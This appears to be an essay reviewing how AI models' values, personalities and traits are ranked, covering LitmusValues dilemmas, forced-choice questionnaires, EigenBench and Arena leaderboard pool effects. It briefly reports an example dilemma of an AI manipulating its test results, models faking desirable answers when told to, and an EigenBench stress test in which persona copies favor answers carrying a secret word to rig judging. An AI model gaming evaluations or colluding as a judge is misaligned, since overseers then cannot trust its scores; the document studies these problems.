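Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, rank values by the actions a model chooses. Their method, LitmusValues, covers 16 values, such as truthfulness, care and privacy, drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but shutting that AI down would halt promising trials for terminal patients. If a model chooses to report the manipulation, truthfulness wins against the values that support hiding it. Each model faces 3,000 dilemmas, and each value receives an Elo score based on its wins and losses.

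All the leading models in the study ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. They disagreed about care, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked among their top three values, while GPT-4.1 ranked it 10th and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11th. In one dilemma, a writing teacher's AI finds a hidden cry for help in a student's essay. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to alert a human, but GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

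Asking models which value matters more gave quite different rankings from those based on their choices in dilemmas. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the correlations between stated and chosen priorities were negative, at −0.12 and −0.32. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in the dilemmas. The dilemma rankings were also more consistent across settings than the stated rankings were across wordings, which is a reason to trust them more as a guide to choices.

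The rankings still depend on how the dilemmas combine the values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and listed the values behind each action, often several at once. In one dilemma, the values listed for playing down a risk are care and protection, and those listed for reporting it are protection, professionalism and truthfulness. A model that chose only on the basis of truthfulness would report the risk, which would also count as a win for professionalism. A value's score therefore depends on which values usually accompany it, which ones oppose it and how much is at stake.

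Chiu and colleagues also calculated separate rankings for values that affect people and values that affect other AI systems. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher for people than for AI systems, and truthfulness ranked 3.8 places lower. The lower rank doesn't show that the models are less truthful towards people, because the 16 values always share the same 16 ranks and some must fall when others rise. A model could be more truthful towards people than towards AI systems and still rank truthfulness lower for people, if it was also much more concerned about people's privacy and fair treatment.

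The same problem affects a comparison across 28 models. Chiu and colleagues correlated each value's Elo score with results on HarmBench, which tests whether models give in to harmful requests, such as for help with cybercrime. Higher results are safer. Six values had significant correlations:

| Value | Correlation with safety on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
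| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
| Sustainability | −0.55 |

Because the scores have a fixed total, their covariances with safe behavior must add up to zero, as with ipsative scores and job performance in people. (The rank correlations that Chiu and colleagues used follow this rule only roughly.) If privacy and truthfulness are associated with safer behavior, some other values must be associated with less safe behavior, even if they do no harm. The negative correlation for care therefore doesn't show that more caring models are more dangerous.

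Chiu and colleagues have separate evidence about care. In the dilemmas, actions that care supported were about twice as likely as other actions to involve a privacy violation, and 1.69 times as likely to involve deception. This is partly a result of the dilemmas themselves, many of which make a caring action require a lie or a breach of privacy. The scores may still be useful as an early warning, because a relative score can predict harmful behavior without showing which value is responsible for it.

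### All pairs of 32 attributes

*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) compared 32 attributes adapted from questionnaires about people's self-image, such as honesty, pride and clarity about one's own preferences. Four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B) chose which of two attributes a future update should improve. Each model judged all 496 possible pairs in both orders and under eight versions of the question, which produced 31,744 responses across the four models.

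In the basic version, honesty won 84.3% of its comparisons, averaged over the four models, and pride won 9.7%, the lowest share. The seven moral qualities on the list averaged 62.2%, and the eight attributes related to self-esteem averaged 25.5%. Yazan concludes that models prioritize usefulness and coherence over self-esteem, but notes that they may have chosen self-esteem less often because they treated their own as sufficient. Likewise, choosing honesty for an update doesn't show that a model is honest, and could even suggest that it could be more honest.

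The 32 attributes form 496 pairs, and each pair produces one win, so the attributes' average win rate is always 50%. The average would be the same for a model that strongly favored all 32 improvements and a model that favored none of them.

The win rates also depend on what else is on the list. If an attribute has a win rate of w against its 31 rivals, and it wins a share q of its comparisons with m new attributes, its new win rate is

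(31w + mq) / (31 + m)

Suppose Yazan had added eight attributes that lost to everything on the original list, or eight that beat everything on it. Without any change in the models' answers to the original questions, the win rates would be:

| | Original list | Eight weak attributes added | Eight strong attributes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 84% | 88% | 67% |
| Moral qualities, average | 62% | 70% | 49% |
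| Self-esteem, average | 26% | 41% | 20% |
| Pride | 10% | 28% | 8% |

The weak additions would nearly triple pride's win rate, while the strong ones would make the models appear indifferent to moral qualities. The actual list has a similar bias because a quarter of it consists of self-esteem attributes that usually lose. If Yazan had left those out, the other 24 attributes would have averaged a 50% win rate instead of 58%.

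Adding an attribute to the pool can also change the ranking. Caring towards the people the model works with won 80.2% of its comparisons, and clarity about the model's own preferences won 79.8%. One new attribute that always beat caring and always lost to clarity would have put clarity ahead, by 80.4% to 77.7%.

Some of Yazan's own findings need careful interpretation for the same reason. When the update was for another AI assistant, pride rose from 17.7% to 37.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, and satisfaction with what it is rose from 8.1% to 41.9% for Gemma. Attributes concerning self-knowledge fell in several models. Yazan describes this rise and fall as an asymmetry, but the two are not independent, because within each model other attributes must lose any wins that self-esteem gains.

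Differences between the four models are even harder to interpret. Honesty's win rate differed by up to 48 points between models and was lowest for Qwen, at 50%. But nearly half of the clear choices made by Qwen and Claude flipped when the two options swapped places. Yazan counts these contradictory answers as ties, which avoids a bias towards either option but pulls every score towards 50%. A model can therefore get a middling score for honesty either because it gives honesty middling priority or because it often picks an option by its position.

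### Matching statements to prevent faking

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested whether forced choice reduces faking in language models as it does in people. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each play 50 invented people with known levels of the Big Five traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness). Each model filled in questionnaires once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression.

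One questionnaire asked for ratings of 60 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The other arranged the same statements in 30 pairs and asked which statement in each pair was more accurate and by how much. Two models had rated how desirable each statement was, and on a sample of personality words their ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's. Paired statements differed in desirability by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale. For example, "Respect others" was paired with "Remain calm under pressure". Okada and colleagues scored the pairs with a Thurstonian item response model.

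Okada and colleagues measured faking as the average change in a trait score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change across the invented people. With ratings, scores on all five traits moved in the flattering direction for all nine models. Most models' overall effects were above 0.5, which they consider too large to accept. With matched pairs, every model's overall effect shrank, typically to below 0.5, and many effects on single traits were close to zero.

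The matched pairs usually recovered the true profiles somewhat less accurately than the ratings did. Under the honest instruction, the average correlation between estimated and true levels was at least 0.5 for most models, but it was often higher with ratings. The comparison slightly favors the ratings, which provided 60 answers, compared with 30 from the pairs.

### Whether the models share a scale

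For each format, Okada and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the answers from all nine language models under both instructions, a total of up to 900 completed questionnaires. A score of 1 for agreeableness therefore formally means the same thing for GPT-5 as for Claude Opus 4.5. The zero point comes from assuming that trait levels average zero across all the questionnaires, so the scores are still norm-referenced.

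The scores share a scale but are not fully comparable, because of how the pairs were built. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares had found that pairing oppositely keyed statements helps most in recovering a person's overall level. Twelve of the 30 pairs have opposite keys, but all twelve involve neuroticism, the one undesirable trait. Replacing neuroticism with its opposite, calmness, removes the opposite keys, so that every pair compares two signs of good traits or two signs of bad ones. The choices therefore hardly change if all five good traits rise by the same amount.

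Faking good produces roughly that sort of rise, so the design would hide much of it no matter how good the scoring was. That was appropriate in this experiment because the invented people stayed the same, so any change had to be faking. But the matched pairs would also hide most of a real rise of the same kind, as they would in questionnaires for people.

The recovery figures don't rule this out. The invented people's good traits correlated with one another at about 0.31 on average. With five traits, error-free scores that showed only how each trait compared with the person's own average would correlate at about 0.74 with the true levels. Okada and colleagues count anything from 0.70 as strong recovery, their top category, so a questionnaire could reach it without measuring anyone's overall level.

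### Forced choice and ratings compared

*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, used classical scoring. Six models rated 120 statements about themselves and also ranked them in blocks of three that were roughly equally desirable. The top statement in a block earned 1 point for its trait, the middle one 0 and the last one −1, with the signs reversed for negatively keyed statements.

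In both formats, the models scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Extraversion was low to moderate in the ratings but much lower in the rankings. Li and colleagues suggest that the rankings are closer to the models' real character, since a language model has no need for parties or friendships. A simpler explanation is the scoring method. If each block contains only desirable or only undesirable statements, as matching tends to ensure, the neuroticism score always equals the sum of the other four trait scores. With conscientiousness and agreeableness high and neuroticism low, extraversion or openness had to be low.

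Li and colleagues conclude that forced choice captures differences between models better than ratings do, though one of their examples suggests otherwise. GPT-3.5 Turbo stood out from the other models in the ratings but looked much more like them in the rankings. The rankings may have removed an error caused by GPT-3.5 Turbo using the rating scale oddly, or they may have removed a real difference between it and the other models on many traits at once.

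Their evidence on reliability is weak too. They report consistency of 0.78 to 0.93 for forced choice and 0.33 to 0.85 for ratings, but the two ranges measure different things. For forced choice, they checked whether a model preferred the same statement when the order of the block changed. A model that ranked at random would score about 0.66. For ratings, they checked whether positive and negative statements about a trait gave similar results, and a model that always answered "neutral" would score a perfect 1. So the higher figures for forced choice don't show that it is more reliable.

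### Statements about one model and about two

The designs differ in many ways, but they support much the same kinds of statement:

| Statement | Do scores from one model's own traits support it? |
|---|---|
| This model puts honesty above warmth. | Yes, for the prompts and list in the test |
| Training raised gentleness relative to arrogance. | Yes |
| Training made this model less arrogant. | No |
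| Honesty ranks higher among this model's values than among that model's. | Yes, if both took the same test |
| This model is more honest than that one. | No |

Saying that a model "puts honesty above warmth" could mean that it adopts honesty when a prompt offers both, acts on honesty in dilemmas, or picks honesty for an update. These rankings can differ widely, as Chiu and colleagues' results for privacy show. A higher overall score for honesty does not guarantee that honesty usually beats warmth when the two are compared directly, because the score also depends on the other traits on the list. Yazan's design allows a direct check because the models compared every pair. The character-training experiment collected only two or three judgments per pair, which is too few for this check.

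A claim that one model is more honest than another requires a direct comparison between the models. The dilemmas partly allow this, because every model faced the same 3,000. A researcher could ignore the Elo scores and count how often each model told the truth when another value supported a lie. That count would not depend on which other models took the test, but it would still depend on which values the dilemmas set against honesty. A model could tell the truth less often than another because it puts less weight on honesty or more weight on protecting patients whom the truth would harm.

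## Experiments that change which models are compared

A direct way to test how much a score depends on the pool is to keep the same models, add others, and check whether the original models' scores change. Chang and colleagues ran such a test for kindness with EigenBench, their method for ranking models on traits that have no answer key. Most other experiments of this kind measure which reply judges prefer overall. They show how a ranking can change, but not how often rankings of warmth or honesty change in that way.

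### How EigenBench works

An EigenBench run needs a group of models, a set of scenarios and a constitution, which here means a written list of criteria for a trait. The constitution for "universal kindness" has eight criteria, including a preference for the response that seems "motivated by actual caring rather than performative concern". Most of the scenarios are questions from r/AskReddit, an online forum.

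Two models answer a scenario without knowing which trait is at stake. A model from the same group then acts as judge. It first comments on each answer separately, then compares the two on each criterion, and may declare a tie. The separate comments make judges more consistent. When Chang and colleagues tried five small models as judges without this step, their preferences formed a cycle in between 5% and 15% of the sets of three answers checked. With the comments, the range was 3% to 6%.

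The next step is to fit a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties and for differences between judges. Each language model gets a list of numbers describing its answers, and each judge gets a list of weights describing what influences its judgments. Together they give s_ij, the strength judge i assigns to model j. These strengths are on the odds scale, unlike those in the earlier Bradley-Terry equation, so a judge that assigns strengths of 3 and 1 to two models prefers the first with odds of three to one, ignoring ties.

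The strengths become a trust matrix, a table whose rows show how each judge divides its trust among all the models, including itself. Without ties, the entry for judge i and model j is

T_ij = s_ij / (s_i1 + s_i2 + … + s_iN)

where N is the number of models. The final trust scores t must satisfy

t_j = t_1 T_1j + t_2 T_2j + … + t_N T_Nj

A model's score is therefore a weighted average of the trust that the judges place in it, where each judge's weight is its own score. Only one set of scores that adds up to 1 satisfies the equation. (The score vector t is an eigenvector of the matrix, hence the name.) The computer finds these scores by starting with equal weights, calculating the scores, using them as the new weights, and repeating until the scores stop changing.

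The weighting assumes that kinder models are better judges of kindness. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the same may not hold for every trait, since plainspoken models may be no better than others at judging plain speech.

The last step converts trust to the Elo scale:

Elo_j = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N t_j)

### Rivals, judges and the number of models

The pool affects this score in three ways. The other models compete with the scored model for each judge's trust, they act as the judges, and their number is N.

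The arithmetic is simplest if all judges agree and never declare a tie. N t_j is then the model's strength divided by the average strength in the pool. Suppose A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, and a third model as strong as A joins them:

| Model | Strength | Score in a pool of two | Score in a pool of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1570 | 1544 |
| B | 1 | 1380 | 1353 |
| C | 3 | | 1544 |

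A and B each lose about 27 points, and the gap between them stays at 191. If C had a strength of 12, A would fall to 1400 and B to 1209. However weak C was, it could raise A and B by at most 70 points. A very strong C can lower them by much more because the formula averages strengths on the odds scale, where one very strong model can raise the average a lot.

When answers can tie, even the gap between A and B depends on the pool. EigenBench gives each model partial credit for ties, summed over all its rivals. If equally strong answers tie a third of the time, a rate within the range Chang and colleagues found, A leads B by 127 points in the pool of two and by 117 in the pool of three.

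If judges disagree, a newcomer can also reverse the order of two models through its judgments. Suppose that A and B, as judges, each give 55% of their trust to A and 45% to B. A then scores 1517 and B scores 1482. When C joins, A and B each give it 40% of their trust and divide the rest between themselves in the same ratio as before. C sees kindness differently and prefers B to A:

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C | Weight of this judge |
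|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 27% | 40% | 28% |
| B | 33% | 27% | 40% | 32% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

B now scores 1494 and A scores 1468. Neither has changed its answers or its opinions, and both still consider A kinder than B.

### Two Claude models join the pool

In their population test, Chang and colleagues scored four models for kindness, then scored them again after adding Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet, or both. They rescaled the results so that the original four always had the same average trust. This removes any shift the four share, leaving only changes in the gaps between them.

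| Model | Original four | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1564 | 1565 | 1575 | 1574 |
| Grok 4 | 1501 | 1499 | 1486 | 1478 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1482 | 1484 | 1477 | 1487 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1424 | 1423 | 1428 | 1428 |

Chang and colleagues call the scores relatively stable, apart from a steady fall for Grok 4. That is fair for the other three models, which never moved more than 11 points from their starting scores. Grok 4 started 19 points ahead of GPT 4.1 and ended 9 points behind, so which of the two scored as kinder depended on whether the Claude models were included. The two were close throughout, since a 19-point Elo lead means winning only about 53% of comparisons.

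The column for Sonnet may have the scores for GPT 4.1 and Grok 4 swapped. In a separate test of different scenarios, Chang and colleagues list scores for the same five models without the rescaling. Rescaling these scores adds about 8 points to each of the original four models. Gemini and DeepSeek then match the column above to within a point, but GPT 4.1 gets 1486 and Grok 4 gets 1476, each almost exactly the column's score for the other. The two sets of figures probably come from the same run, with those two names swapped in one set.

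The pattern is much more consistent if the swap is in the population test. Grok 4 then scores about 1500 in both pools without Sonnet and about 1477 in both pools with it, while GPT 4.1 stays between 1482 and 1487 throughout. In that case, Sonnet would account for nearly all of the change and Haiku for almost none.

The table has no confidence intervals, so some of the change may be chance. It also can't show whether Sonnet affected Grok 4's score as a rival or as a judge, because Sonnet became both at once. A cleaner experiment would add new models first only as judges and then only as competitors. EigenBench allows judges that don't compete. In one run with six models, Chang and colleagues gave part of the judging weight to two people. The scores from the models alone generally fell between the scores implied by each person's judgments, so changing only the judges can move a score in either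 direction.

The choice of scenarios mattered more than the pool. Grok 4 and GPT 4.1 scored within 10 points of each other on the Reddit questions in the five-model pool, but Grok 4 led by 156 points on prompts that volunteers wrote for OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project. Rewording the constitution had less effect. When five models each wrote their own version of a constitution for conservatism, the standard deviation of each model's score across the five versions was at most 16 points, and the versions did not noticeably favor the models that wrote them.

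### A 1579 in one pool and a 1567 in another

Chang and colleagues also used EigenBench to check whether the character training of Maiya and colleagues had worked. They compared six small models on the "loving" constitution:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to be loving | 1579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to be loving | 1573 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1468 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1447 |
| Mistral 7B | 1434 |
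| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 1426 |

In this pool, training moved Llama from last place to nearly level with the version that had the constitution in its instructions. The judges placed about 2.3 times as much trust in the trained version as in the unchanged one.

The top score of 1579, which went to a small Llama model with loving instructions, can't be compared directly with the 1567 that Gemini 2.5 Pro received for kindness in the five-model pool, because the constitutions and the pools were different. Even with the same constitution, 1579 would mean only that this Llama scored well above the average of six small models, four of which had no loving instructions or training. The same Llama would score 1500 in a pool of equally loving models.

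The two loving versions also lowered the other four models' scores. If they had been left out and the judges had otherwise divided their trust in the same proportions, each of the four would have scored about 55 points more. The unchanged Llama would have scored about 1482 instead of 1426, without being any more loving.

EigenBench weights each judge by its trust score, so the two loving versions also supplied 52% of the judging weight. This is by design, but it means that the models being tested had more influence over what counted as loving than the other judges combined. A stronger check would use judges with no connection to the training.

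### How well the rankings match other evidence

Chang and colleagues asked seven people, including some of the study's authors, to judge eight models' kindness on about 50 scenarios each. They measured disagreement between two judges by adding up the differences in their trust scores, which gives a number from 0 (identical scores) to 2. Disagreement averaged 0.313 both between two people and between a person and a model, so they conclude that models match human judgments about as closely as people match each other's.

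The reported average distance between people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Leaving out those seven zeros raises the average to 0.366, so the models agreed with people somewhat better than people agreed with one another. Part of the disagreement between people is probably noise, because each person judged so few scenarios.

A second check used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. The resulting ranking matched the order by true accuracy for 93 of the 105 pairs of models. This is good evidence that models can rank one another sensibly, at least on questions that have correct answers.

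Grok 3 Mini answered 84% of the GPQA questions correctly and GPT 3.5 Turbo 31%, but their trust scores convert to Elo scores of 1517 and 1443, only 74 points apart. A reader couldn't tell from those Elo scores that one model got most of the questions right and the other got most of them wrong. Readers can look up accuracy for GPQA, but there is no equivalent figure for kindness.

### Changing the judges

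Chang and colleagues also tried to corrupt their own method. They started with three personas (sets of instructions for how a model should behave) and added up to five copies of a fourth, which was instructed to use a secret word in its answers and to favor any answer containing it. The copies' scores rose quickly as more were added, but the scores of the original three hardly changed relative to one another, even when the copies were in the majority. The copies did not always follow the instruction to favor answers containing the word, and Chang and colleagues expect that more forceful instructions would have moved them to the top of the ranking.

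Judges can favor related models without any such instructions. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compares panels of judge models with a four-judge panel balanced across model families. A panel with one judge from the same family as one of the two candidates gave a different result from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of results. Single-family panels differed most, in 22.1% of comparisons for Alibaba's Qwen models and 58.3% for Google's Gemma models.

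The effect on final rankings can be much smaller. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel models' outputs are, includes four models from the same company as one of its judges. If that judge had been favoring them, removing it should have lowered their ranks, but three kept the same rank and the fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, moved up. A bias that changes many close individual comparisons may not change the order of models if the gaps between them are wide enough.

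Adding more judges is a limited remedy because judges can share the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The models made so many of the same mistakes that their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones, and the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. A larger pool of judges in EigenBench may therefore narrow the confidence intervals without correcting a mistaken idea of kindness that most of the judges share.

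The pool can also affect a judgment by changing what the judge sees alongside an answer. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that judging models rated the same answer differently when they had information about other models' answers, and that the direction of the change varied by judge. If this happens with warmth, a reply could seem warmer next to a curt one than next to a gushing one. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this effect because it uses the same strength for a reply in every comparison.

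### Copies of a model

A company can change the pool by submitting the same model twice. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether this benefits the company on websites such as Chatbot Arena. They assumed that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so only chance could make two copies score differently.

Chance turns out to be enough. Each copy gets its own votes and therefore its own random error, and the company benefits from whichever copy does best. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the better of two copies scores on average 0.56 standard errors above the true value, and the best of six scores 1.27 above it. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. In their simplest example, n companies have equally good models, so each has a 1 in n chance of coming first. A company that submits k copies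 raises its chance to

k / (k + n − 1)

With ten companies, three copies raise the chance from 10% to 25%.

Hays and colleagues prove that competition between a copy and the original doesn't cancel the benefit when there are enough models and enough votes per pair. The result also requires that the model has a real chance of coming first in some category the company cares about, and that the company is not already certain to win that category.

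To estimate the size of the effect, they simulated new votes for the models on Arena, as the website is now called, treating the scores published on January 1, 2026 as true. They added one to five copies of one model at a time. In the categories for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, a single copy raised some models by about eight places on average. These categories had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and the models that gained most had many rivals with similar scores. Gains were much smaller in the main text category, which has more votes per pair, and mostly disappeared for the very best and very worst models.

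Hays and colleagues' remedy requires each company to rank its own models in advance. No model may then score higher than any model that its maker ranked above it. If a company submits two copies of a model, the lower-ranked copy can no longer win by luck, so the pair does only as well as the copy ranked first. In the simulations, this reduced the average gain from copying to about zero, although a few models still gained up to two places. Hays and colleagues note a loophole on live leaderboards, where a company could submit copies one at a time, ranking each new copy first, until one got lucky.

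These results concern overall preference, but the argument depends only on random error, so it would apply equally to a ranking for warmth. The effect can arise without any intent to cheat. If a researcher includes six nearly identical versions of one company's model and two of another's, the first company has more chances to produce the study's "warmest model".

Copies can also alter a ranking without any random error if judges disagree about what matters. In the earlier example of the bereaved dog owner, A beat B 60% of the time, but B ranked first because it always beat C. Now add exact copies of A, which tie with A on average:

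| Copies of A in the pool | A's average win rate | B's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 57% | 60% |
| 3 | 55% | 55% |
| 4 | 54% | 52% |

With four copies, A moves ahead of B because most of B's comparisons are now against a model it usually loses to. More votes would not change this order, since these are already the true win rates.

### Copies of a prompt

Liu and colleagues duplicated prompts instead of models. They had 17 models answer 500 prompts from a collection designed to tell strong models apart, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare every pair of models' answers to each prompt eight times. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first in the ranking, possibly because it favored its own answers. After they added 250 copies of prompts on which it had done badly, it dropped well down the Elo ranking, although no answers or judgments had changed.

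A model's overall win rate is an average over prompts, so adding prompts can change it. If a model wins 60% of its comparisons on the original 500 prompts but only 10% on 250 added ones, its overall win rate falls to 43%. A warmth test with many near-copies of one scenario, such as users grieving for a pet, would favor whichever model handles that scenario best.

Liu and colleagues propose ratings based on game theory. In their game, one player chooses a prompt and earns points when it separates two models. Two other players each choose a model and earn points when theirs gives the better answer. The ratings come from an equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. A model's rating is what a player would gain or lose by switching to it. Under this method, copies of a prompt share the influence of a single prompt, so Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first even with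 500 added prompts.

The method needs a rule for choosing among equilibria because this game has many. Liu and colleagues computed 128 equilibria that gave different ratings. The ratings are also still comparative. They are protected against copies, but adding a strong new model unlike the existing ones could change the equilibrium and therefore every model's rating.

They also simulated what happens when developers keep releasing models designed to top the ranking. With Elo ratings, the models increasingly specialized in whichever skill was most common among the initial prompts. Adding prompts chosen for how well they separated the existing models made the specialization worse. With the equilibrium ratings, models continued to improve across skills. If the same process applied to traits, a lopsided set of scenarios could eventually shape the models as well as their scores.

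### Taking a model out

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, studied the effect of removing a model and all its votes. For each of seven datasets, they estimated which competitor's removal would disturb the Bradley-Terry ranking most, removed it, and fitted the ranking again. Two of the datasets cover basketball and tennis. The other five compare AI models on overall preference:

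| Dataset | Share of votes removed | Models that changed rank | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 6.2% | 28 | 10 places |
| Chatbot Arena, judging models | 6.2% | 25 | 5 places |
| Vision Arena | 14.1% | 2 | 2 places |
| WebDev Arena | 23.2% | 5 | 2 places |
| MT-Bench, mostly expert judges | 30.3% | 0 | none |

Most of the order stayed the same despite the change of ten places. The correlation between the old and new rankings for the human votes implies that only about 29 of the 1,953 remaining pairs of models swapped places. The reported changes are also close to worst cases, because Oyarhoseini and colleagues looked for the most influential model in each dataset.

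It isn't clear how many of the swaps happened because the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. The dataset has 57,477 human votes on 64 models, or about 28 per pair, so many neighboring models must be nearly tied. Removing one model discards about 3,600 votes, including indirect evidence about how the others compare. That would reorder some close neighbors even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right. Discarding the same number of votes at random and counting the swaps would show how much of the effect comes from the missing model.

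A handful of votes can change some rankings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing a very small fraction of votes could change the top rankings on most of the platforms it tested. Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended this to adding and reversing votes. Among the 57,477 human votes, removing five well-chosen ones or reversing three changed which model came first. In MT-Bench, which has only 3,355 judgments, it took 92 removals or 46 reversals.

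Removing or reversing votes at random had almost no effect on the overall order, so these figures are more a reason to worry about manipulation and near-ties than about ordinary error. A ranking is also harder to upset if one model must have a clear statistical lead to be ranked above another. Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to remove two votes to move the model in 23rd place above the one in 22nd, but 19 to move it so far ahead that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped.

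## What live leaderboards show

Public leaderboards add and drop models while people keep quoting their scores, so they show how a changing pool affects scores in everyday use. They are weaker evidence than the experiments because the voters, prompts and scoring rules often change along with the pool. Most also measure overall preference or task success, and only a few score traits.

The best-documented case is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley and became a company in 2025. It now runs separate leaderboards for text, images, video, programming and other uses.

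### How models enter and leave Arena

Arena lists a publicly available model on its leaderboard once the model has collected at least 1,000 votes and its rating has settled, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. If the public loses access to the model within 30 days of launch, Arena removes it. Companies can also test unreleased models under anonymous labels and withdraw them before any score appears.

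Arena may retire a model because nobody can use it any more, because its maker has released a newer one in the same series, or because several companies offer models that are both cheaper and better. The last two reasons apply mainly to models that others have overtaken. The pool therefore tends to get stronger both when models arrive and when they leave.

Arena added a model to at least one of its leaderboards on about 150 of the 299 days from January 1 to October 26, 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It added one to the text leaderboard on about 70 of those days, or roughly one in four. A model's text scores from January and October therefore come from very different pools, even if its name and responses are the same.

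The leaderboard also doesn't list every model that its scores depend on. Arena guarantees that at least one model in every comparison is public, but its guarantee that both are public covers only 20% of comparisons. Votes involving retired models also still count after those models leave the leaderboard. Arena explained in August 2025 that these votes help to estimate the strengths of the remaining models.

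### From Elo updates to a Bradley-Terry fit

Arena's first leaderboard used sequential Elo, which adjusts two models' scores after each vote, so the result depends on the order of the votes. Suppose two models start at 1000, the step size K is 32, and each wins one of their two comparisons. The model that wins the first ends on about 998.5 and the model that wins the second ends on about 1001.5, because the more recent win counts for more.

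Giving recent results more weight makes more sense for chess players, who improve and decline, than for a language model whose maker leaves it unchanged. In December 2023, Arena's researchers switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, so the order of the votes no longer mattered.

The switch also meant that a model's score could change after it stopped receiving votes. Sequential Elo leaves such a score fixed, but a Bradley-Terry fit re-estimates the strengths of the model's old opponents at every update. If new votes raise the estimated strength of a model it used to beat, its own estimated strength goes up too.

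The fit leaves the zero point open, so Arena has to choose one. In code it published in 2024, Arena fixed the score of one model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, at 1114 and shifted all the others to match. On that scale, a model that scores 1500 leads Mixtral by 386 points, which means odds of about nine to one in its favor against Mixtral.

Because the scale is anchored to Mixtral, adding strong new models gives them higher scores rather than lowering the older models' scores, as would happen if the average were fixed. But any error in Mixtral's estimated strength affects every published score. And a recent model's odds of beating Mixtral are predicted from a long chain of other comparisons, since voters may never have compared the two directly.

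### Silent retirements

Arena's retirements became controversial in 2025. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 243 public models and found that 205 of them were receiving few or no new votes, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The losses fell more heavily on open models than on proprietary ones. (The paper's better-known complaint, that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, concerns the benefit of submitting near-copies.)

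Retiring models would do little harm if voters kept asking the same kinds of question. The paper therefore simulated a leaderboard on which the mix of prompts changes over time, and found that the rankings differed depending on whether all the models stayed or some left.

Suppose model R beats model B in 70% of comparisons on everyday conversation but only 20% on programming. The site's users ask 100 conversational questions and then, some months later, 100 programming questions.

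| | R's wins on conversation | R's wins on programming | R's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R stays | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 45% |
| R retires before the change | 70 of 100 | none held | 70% |

B overtakes R if R stays, but if R retires early, R permanently keeps its better record. Early retirement also lowers B's score, because all of B's comparisons with R are then of the kind at which B does badly.

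The prompts on Arena change over time. In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into comparisons partway through. Arena noted that these chats had longer and harder questions, more programming and more detailed instructions. It also had to correct for two new biases, one towards the reply on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to. Models retired before March 2026, when Arena began these conversions, have no votes of this kind.

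### Thinly linked comparisons

Retiring models can also leave too few comparisons between older and newer ones. The Bradley-Terry model can rank two models that have never been compared directly if comparisons with other models connect them, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* warns that the results become unreliable when those connections are sparse.

Suppose the only link between two groups of models is one pair, with one model from each group, and voters compared that pair 20 times and split evenly. The standard error of the gap between those two models is about 78 Elo points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 150 points either way. Every comparison between models in different groups includes that uncertainty, even if there are millions of votes within each group. With 2,000 comparisons of the linking pair, the interval would shrink to about 15 points either way.

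More votes would not make an indirect comparison reliable if its links came from different kinds of prompt. Say R beat B 60% of the time on last year's questions, and B beats a newcomer, N, 60% of the time on this year's. If we multiply the odds, we would expect R to beat N 69% of the time. But no voter has compared R with N, and R might lose to N most of the time if it is bad at this year's questions.

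In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena said it planned to make improvements as a result of discussions with its critics. Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired from comparisons and why, which answers the complaint about secrecy. It also weights votes so that pairs of models with many comparisons do not dominate the fit. With this weighting, Arena says, the scores "remain unbiased" however often it shows each model.

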